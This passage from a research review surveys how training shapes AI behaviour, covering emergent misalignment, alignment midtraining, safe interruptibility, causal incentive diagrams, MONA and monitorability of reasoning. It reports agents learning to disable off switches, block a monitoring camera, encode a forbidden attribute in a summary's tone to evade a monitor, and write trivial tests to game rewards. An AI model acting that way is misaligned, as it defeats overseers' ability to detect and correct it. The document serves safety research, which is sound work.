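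Nadaf removed a set of persona-related directions from Qwen's activations throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow task, so the experiment doesn't show that these directions cause only the spread of misalignment beyond that task.

Li and colleagues argue that the persona explanation is misleading. They compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. The models fine-tuned on insecure code gave worse answers when questions resembled the training data, but the models instructed to be evil showed no such pattern on average. Li and colleagues also looked for a common direction of misalignment in the activations. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the misalignment rate of a model trained on bad medical advice from 4.5% to 15.3%.

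This is good evidence against the idea that a single evil character takes over completely. It is weaker evidence against personas in general, because a model might adopt a persona more strongly in some situations than in others. Zhao and Wu (2026) develop this idea in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using 120 fine-tuned models. They propose that a learned behaviour spreads if training changes a default persona that influences every context, and mostly stays in one context if training changes a persona specific to that context.

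The persona model has a bigger weakness as a forecasting method. Insecure code fits a malicious, careless or sarcastic character, and the model provides no way to estimate how likely each one is. Most of its successes are also explanations of results that people already knew. It helps little with subliminal learning, since a reader could not tell from a list of numbers that its author likes owls.

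Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. A forum post, *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, suggests that the account may hold under light reinforcement learning but fail once heavy training favours strategies that no human character would use. The post gives no data on at what point that would happen.

### Forecasts from the data

Some researchers have tried to predict these changes by running the training data through the model before training it. Li and colleagues averaged a model's activations on the fine-tuning prompts, then measured how far each of 822 test questions was from this average. After fine-tuning, the closest questions generally drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent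 Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

Li's figure overstates how predictable individual questions are, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at similar distances and reported the result from the network layer with the best correlation. The method ranks questions but doesn't predict how often the answers will be harmful. Distance couldn't explain why adding a few random tokens to a question greatly changed how harmful the answers were. Putting the same training content in another format, such as writing advice as code, roughly halved misalignment on average.

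*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a model shows a trait in the training domain with how often it shows it elsewhere. In five fine-tuned models, the two rates often lay on a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. If the rate elsewhere were always one standard deviation lower, a model that shows the trait 50% of the time in the training domain would show it 16% of the time elsewhere, and one that shows it 84% of the time in the training domain would show it 50% elsewhere. But a forecaster needs results from earlier fine-tuned models to find the line.

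Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict the rate itself without any training. Their method averages the untrained model's activations at the end of each training example, multiplies the average by a constant, and adds the result to the activations while the model answers test questions. They tried it on datasets with biases that neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could detect. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

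| Target of the hidden bias | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but missed most of the increase, and the forecast for New York was in the wrong direction. Training on neutral data also reduced the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so something about fine-tuning itself seems to have removed it. The averaged activations did not show this effect.

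The good forecasts are also less impressive than they look. Mengru Wang and colleagues tried a range of constants and reported the best result for each case, but a developer who had not yet trained the model wouldn't know which constant to choose. The biased datasets contained only biased examples, whereas real training data would mix them with ordinary ones. The method is still useful as a quick warning, since it takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning and detected a rise in the preference for Reagan from only four examples.

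The researchers also tested it on insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe responses to 45.4% of attack prompts, up from 40.8% before training and close to the forecast of 44.9%. But training on secure code raised the rate more, to 47.9%, so this experiment didn't reproduce the contrast between insecure and secure code that makes emergent misalignment surprising.

### Teaching good character in advance

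If models learn their characters from text, developers might improve them by adding text about well-behaved AI systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, supports this idea. Assistants behaved better after training on more text about well-behaved AI systems and worse after training on more text about badly behaved ones. Developers can add such text during midtraining, which continues next-token training on chosen documents between pretraining and post-training.

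OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests whether the effect persists in a more capable model, using three runs of a model similar to o4-mini. One run used 230,000 of Tice's documents about AI systems that choose the right action, another used the same number about systems that choose the wrong one, and the third used neither. All three then had the same reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but no safety training.

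On multiple-choice questions like the scenarios in the documents, the models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice had found. In ordinary conversations, the two models trained on extra documents mostly scored about the same as each other and at least as well as the model trained without any. The documents about bad behaviour led to better scores on a test of concern for human well-being. On agentic tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misbehaviour might make it easier for a model to learn good behaviour later, but has no firm explanation. The result counts against a simple version of the persona model, in which a model behaves like the AI characters in its training data.

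In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that later training can easily override what a model learns from such documents. Their models had to choose crews for trading ships. Some first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when it costs more. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew that satisfied the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time.

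When the researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. A similar share of unusual levels had been enough to change what the CoinRun agents pursued. But in ordinary conversation, the two versions of the model knew the charter equally well and endorsed it about equally often, so an evaluator who only asked the models about their values wouldn't have noticed the difference.

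Midtraining only partly filled gaps in the later examples. When those examples covered five of the charter's seven rules, the model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on the charter. This improvement shrank when the researchers replaced midtraining documents that showed the two rules in action with general descriptions of them.

In a further experiment with a Gemma model, the effect of reading about the charter also depended on the later training algorithm. Reading about it raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points with GRPO and no written reasoning. When the model did write out its reasoning, it often used the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the most profitable crew anyway.

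## Safety properties written into the training procedure

Later training can easily override what a model has learned from documents about good behaviour, as the charter experiment showed. A developer might therefore prefer a safeguard that depends less on what the model learns from its data. Some researchers have tried to build one into the training procedure by choosing an update rule or a source of reward under which a certain kind of dangerous behaviour gets no reward. If this works, the algorithm's description predicts something useful about every model trained with it.

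Before relying on a safety property written into the training procedure, a developer needs to know whether it is visible in the code and whether it still holds when a large network only approximates the agent in the theory. Developers train many models and keep those that perform best, so the property must also hold after that selection. Regulators and the public will want to know whether anyone outside the company can check it.

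### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The shutdowns make going outside less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. Another agent might learn to disable its off switch for the same reason. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

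They compare two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$. When the action earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, Q-learning makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

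and Sarsa makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right]$$

In Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. Q-learning instead uses the best action available in the new state, whatever the agent does there.

Orseau and Armstrong's example has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 or move to state 2 and earn 1. In state 2, action A earns 1 and action B earns 0, and the operator sometimes forces the agent to take B. We assume that both actions lead back to state 1 and that the operator intervenes half the time.

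Without interruptions, the best policy earns 1 at every step, for a total value of 2. Suppose the agent has already learned the correct values for this case, which are 2 for A and 1 for B in state 2, and 1.9 for staying in state 1. It moves to state 2, and the operator forces it to take B. Q-learning updates the value of moving towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the value stays at 2. Sarsa updates it towards 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Over many visits, half of them interrupted, Sarsa's target averages 1.75, which is less than 1.9, so the agent starts to avoid state 2. The table shows the values the two algorithms eventually reach.

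| Algorithm | Value of moving to state 2 | Value of staying in state 1 | Choice in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.0 | 1.9 | Move |
| Sarsa | 1.7 | 1.8 | Stay |

Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. When the operator interrupts, the program updates the table with an action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the action the operator forced. Someone who understands the update rule can therefore tell from it whether an algorithm has this property.

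Even here, the result depends on the rest of the program. If the program records that the agent chose A in state 2 and earned 0, when the operator had forced it to take B, Q-learning attributes the lost reward to A and ends up with the same values as Sarsa. In the small grid world of *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent that learns from interruptions discovers by trial and error that it should go out of its way to disable the button and then return to the cell that gives reward. It earns 9,945 points, slightly below the maximum possible without interruptions.

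The proof for Q-learning also requires a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The operator must interrupt at random, with a probability that approaches 1 slowly enough to leave time for exploration. A large network can't meet these conditions. It also has no separate table entry for each state, so an update for one situation changes its estimates for others. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent, which learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment, can be safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense. This agent is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown, but no computer could run it.

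Language models are trained with policy gradient methods, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classifies, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible without modification. For example, if a developer stops a language-model agent whenever it does something risky and scores the unfinished attempt 0, GRPO would make everything in the attempt less likely, including whatever let the developer notice the risk. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving interrupted attempts out of the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. They leave open whether all methods of this kind can be easily fixed.

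Selecting among trained agents can remove the property even when they use Q-learning. In the two-state example, an agent that keeps moving to state 2 earns about 1.67 in total while the interruptions continue, and one that stays in state 1 earns 1.8. A developer who trained several agents and kept the one with the highest reward would therefore keep one that avoids interruptions. Evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and favour those that score well, build this selection into the algorithm. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), such methods account for every effect of an interruption and learn to disable the off switch.

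The names of the algorithms are not a reliable guide either. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that whether an algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following doesn't predict how it responds to modified actions, although researchers had used this distinction to explain the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa. One natural extension of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning.

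### Reading incentives from a diagram

The two-state example needed a calculation for each algorithm. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general method that uses only a diagram of the set-up, called a causal influence diagram. The diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one or more for what the agent is trying to maximise, and others for relevant facts about the world. An arrow means that the first node affects the second, and an arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent can observe that fact.

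An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a way to increase the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect a user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions.

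For example, suppose a user would initially click on an apolitical post 30% of the time and a political one 25% of the time, but seeing the political post changes their opinions and raises its click rate to 40%. A system rewarded for actual clicks will show the political post, while one rewarded for the clicks that a fixed model predicts from the user's original opinions will show the apolitical post. In the second case, posts still affect the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward.

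The same method can identify which facts an optimal decision might depend on. In another of their examples, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades. The system isn't given an applicant's race, but race affects which high school the applicant attended, and the school affects grades. An optimal predictor that uses the school as an input may therefore depend on race. If the university removes that input, no causal path leads from race to the prediction, so the prediction can't depend on race.

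The absence of a path guarantees that no optimal agent has the incentive, whatever the numbers are, but the presence of a path shows only that an optimal agent would have the incentive for some numbers.

The diagram also has to be correct. A diagram of the intended set-up in the Hugging Face incident, for example, would have had no arrows between the agents, but they communicated anyway. An outsider can easily check the reasoning from a published diagram but can't tell from the diagram alone whether an arrow is missing. And the theorem describes optimal decisions, whereas a trained network may behave in ways that bring it no reward, as the CoinRun agents did.

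### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses such a diagram to design a training method for Google DeepMind that prevents multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through several steps that wouldn't earn it on their own. For example, an agent might disable a test in one step and benefit in the next. People may not recognise such a plan, so the method should work even if the overseer can't detect it.

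Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step $i$ to maximise the expected value of all the rewards from then on:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right]$$

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, considers only the current step:

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer must make without seeing the action's results. No path in the diagram runs from the action through later rewards to this objective. The agent therefore has no incentive to influence later rewards, though it may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

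Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial environments. In two of them, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model completed a task in two steps, and both methods gave the same reward for each step. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected training on the first.

In the programming environment, the model writes ten tests for a problem and then a program meant to pass them. A second language model rates whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. Suppose easy and thorough tests are both rated 0.9, and the program scores 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. The environment adds a tenth of the test rating to the program's score, so the totals are 1.09 and 0.69. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours the easy tests, while MONA favours neither because it rewards the tests only for their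 rating.

The models behaved as this calculation suggests. Across ten runs of each method, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but trivial tests, and programs that did well on those tests but badly on a separate set of good ones. Models trained with MONA got lower measured reward but wrote better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, and they think this instruction affected training in subtle ways.

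In the loan environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten version alone. In the made-up data, cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100%. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. Given two applications with identical finances, it wrote that the Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio and that the English applicant had very little disposable income. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. Models trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect their decisions.

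The remaining environment is a grid in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that delivers one box in 10 steps earns 0.90, but it can earn 1.70 by blocking the camera and delivering both boxes in 30 steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, and agents trained with MONA did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference using the researchers' published code.

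Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction environment in which they expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two agents to collude. The agents tried various ways to coordinate, such as hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but settled on honest competition under both ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether MONA helps.

MONA gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned the move, because nobody would have approved it in advance. In theory, perfect approval would lead to the best possible policy. If the approval instead reflects how well a human expert would do from the next step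 onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert, provided training finds the best policy for that objective. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they consider the risks still limited enough to handle by other means.

A reader can easily see the short horizon in the code, but to check whether the approval is independent of outcomes, they would have to trace where every approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The model again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone. An overseer who consulted a prediction market could have the same problem, since traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high score.

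Even a correct implementation doesn't rule out reward hacking. A model can still hack within a single step, for example by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It may also retain harmful behaviours from earlier training, and Farquhar and colleagues say that a behaviour can still occur after the incentive for it is removed. The experiments with language models had only two steps, so they are limited evidence about agents that work for days.

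### When an outer loop restores the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a short horizon in the code doesn't always produce a short-sighted agent. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would increase performance, and "revealed" if the learner would find that behaviour with enough training. A short horizon is supposed to hide an incentive without removing it.

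In the test, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. The table shows the agent's reward at each step.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. An agent that considers only its current reward should therefore defect. Cooperation is harmless here, but it shows that the agent has learned to give up current reward for future reward, which the designers wanted to prevent.

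Agents trained with a basic policy gradient and a discount factor of zero learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth and slightly changes the copies' settings. The reward and the short horizon stayed the same, but with large populations the agents often learned to cooperate. Agents that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so population-based training copied them.

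The incentive returned even when the outer loop ran after every step, because an agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated and is benefiting from it. The same correlation can make a short horizon ineffective even without an outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It mostly saw the rewards for defecting twice in a row and for cooperating twice in a row, and the reward for cooperating twice is higher.

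The researchers also simulated a news service in which recommendations change users' interests and drive some users away. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the user base faster. At low accuracy it caused less change than ordinary training, and it caused more only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Tests on weak models could therefore miss this problem in stronger ones.

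A possible remedy is to rotate the agents through separate copies of the environment, so that one agent's investment benefits another. Rotation nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, although the rate remained as high as 20% in some small populations. Rotation didn't work well in the news simulation.

AI companies run a similar outer loop by hand when they compare training runs and keep the recipe that produces the best results. Suppose a company trained several agents with MONA, varied how it computed approval, and kept the version that completed the most real projects. The company might end up with an approval method that lets outcomes influence training again, even if each agent's training code looked short-sighted. The experiments don't show that this happens with language models, and a company that compares a few runs applies much less selection than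 a program that copies weights throughout training. Choosing the best of 16 runs gives at most 4 bits of information, but the experiments with tiny adapters showed that a few bits can matter. An outsider would need a record of the discarded runs to assess the risk.

### Designing the reward

Byrnes would put the safety property in the reward function, because he expects agents with simpler rewards to become ruthless. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he calls for research on which reward functions would make reinforcement-learning agents safe. A companion post, *Reward Function Design*, suggests starting with human social instincts. Byrnes says he has made some progress but does not have a complete answer.

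Reading a reward function's code may not show exactly what it rewards, even though this property ought to be the easiest to inspect. The human example, as Byrnes explains it, depends on rewarding thoughts as well as actions. To do the same, the reward function would have to find the part of the agent's learned world model that represents another person's feelings, and that part could differ between training runs. This would probably require a second trained network to interpret the first, and a reader of the code couldn't tell exactly what that network rewards. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

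Selection might weaken the property if considerate agents get less done, although evolution left most people with some concern for others.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI applies a simpler rule to its current models. It says that automated graders don't see a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning, so the reasoning earns no reward for looking good. Monitors can still read it to look for misbehaviour. Farquhar and colleagues give a reason for such a rule. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the training may remove the misbehaviour that the monitor catches and leave the kind it misses.

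One of their mistakes suggests that the rule removes only part of the problem. In a loan experiment, they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out of the summary and encoded it in the tone, probably because it tended to avoid the subject before this training. So models can learn to hide information even without a penalty for stating it openly.

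GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, shows that the rule guarantees little. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's report of a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company also says that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

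The rule about graders also doesn't restrict the architecture. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that can pass a token through the same layers several times. A model that repeats its 100 layers four times runs 400 layers of computation before it writes anything, so it may need to write down less of its reasoning. The experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't claim that looping had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

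An employee with access to the training code can check whether any grader receives the model's reasoning. Even if none does, rewards for the answer can change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Staff can also select for harmless-looking reasoning by preferring checkpoints that show it. Outsiders can't inspect the code, but with access to the reasoning they could measure how useful it is to a monitor. This tests the trained model directly and doesn't require knowing what the graders received.

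### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI also called for safety cases before frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries.

A safety case written before training has to rely on the training procedure, the data, results from smaller models and a plan for the run. These predict the loss better than they predict particular abilities or changes of character. An argument that the run will stay contained, and that staff will stop it if certain measurements cross a threshold, could be more convincing than an argument that the resulting model will behave well.

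OpenAI set a partial precedent for delaying training in August 2026, when it kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it had moved them to environments that met stricter security requirements. An outside inspector could check such requirements before a run begins, since they concern computers and access rights and don't depend on what the model will learn. OpenAI's usual risk assessment comes later, since according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the assessment applies to models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internally deployed models that might get around oversight.

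### What the law asks providers to document

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose AI models must keep. It covers their training methods and techniques, their main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what they designed the model to optimise. It also covers the architecture, number of parameters, source and selection of training data, and computation used. For models with systemic risk, providers must add their evaluation results and, where applicable, describe adversarial testing and changes such as fine-tuning and alignment training.

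This amounts to the algorithm description and an outline of the rest of the training recipe. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask to see it, but the public can't. Providers must, however, publish a summary of the training content. If the description is detailed enough, an official could learn from it whether a provider's graders read the model's reasoning, or whether its agents learn from the outcomes of long tasks.

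The annex requires providers to describe their methods but doesn't require those methods to have any safety property. An outline of the data might also omit details that matter, such as the stated purpose of the requests in Betley's experiment. The annex doesn't specifically require providers to report the runs they discarded, either. An official could therefore read an accurate description of a short-sighted training method without learning that the provider had chosen among its models by their long-term results.
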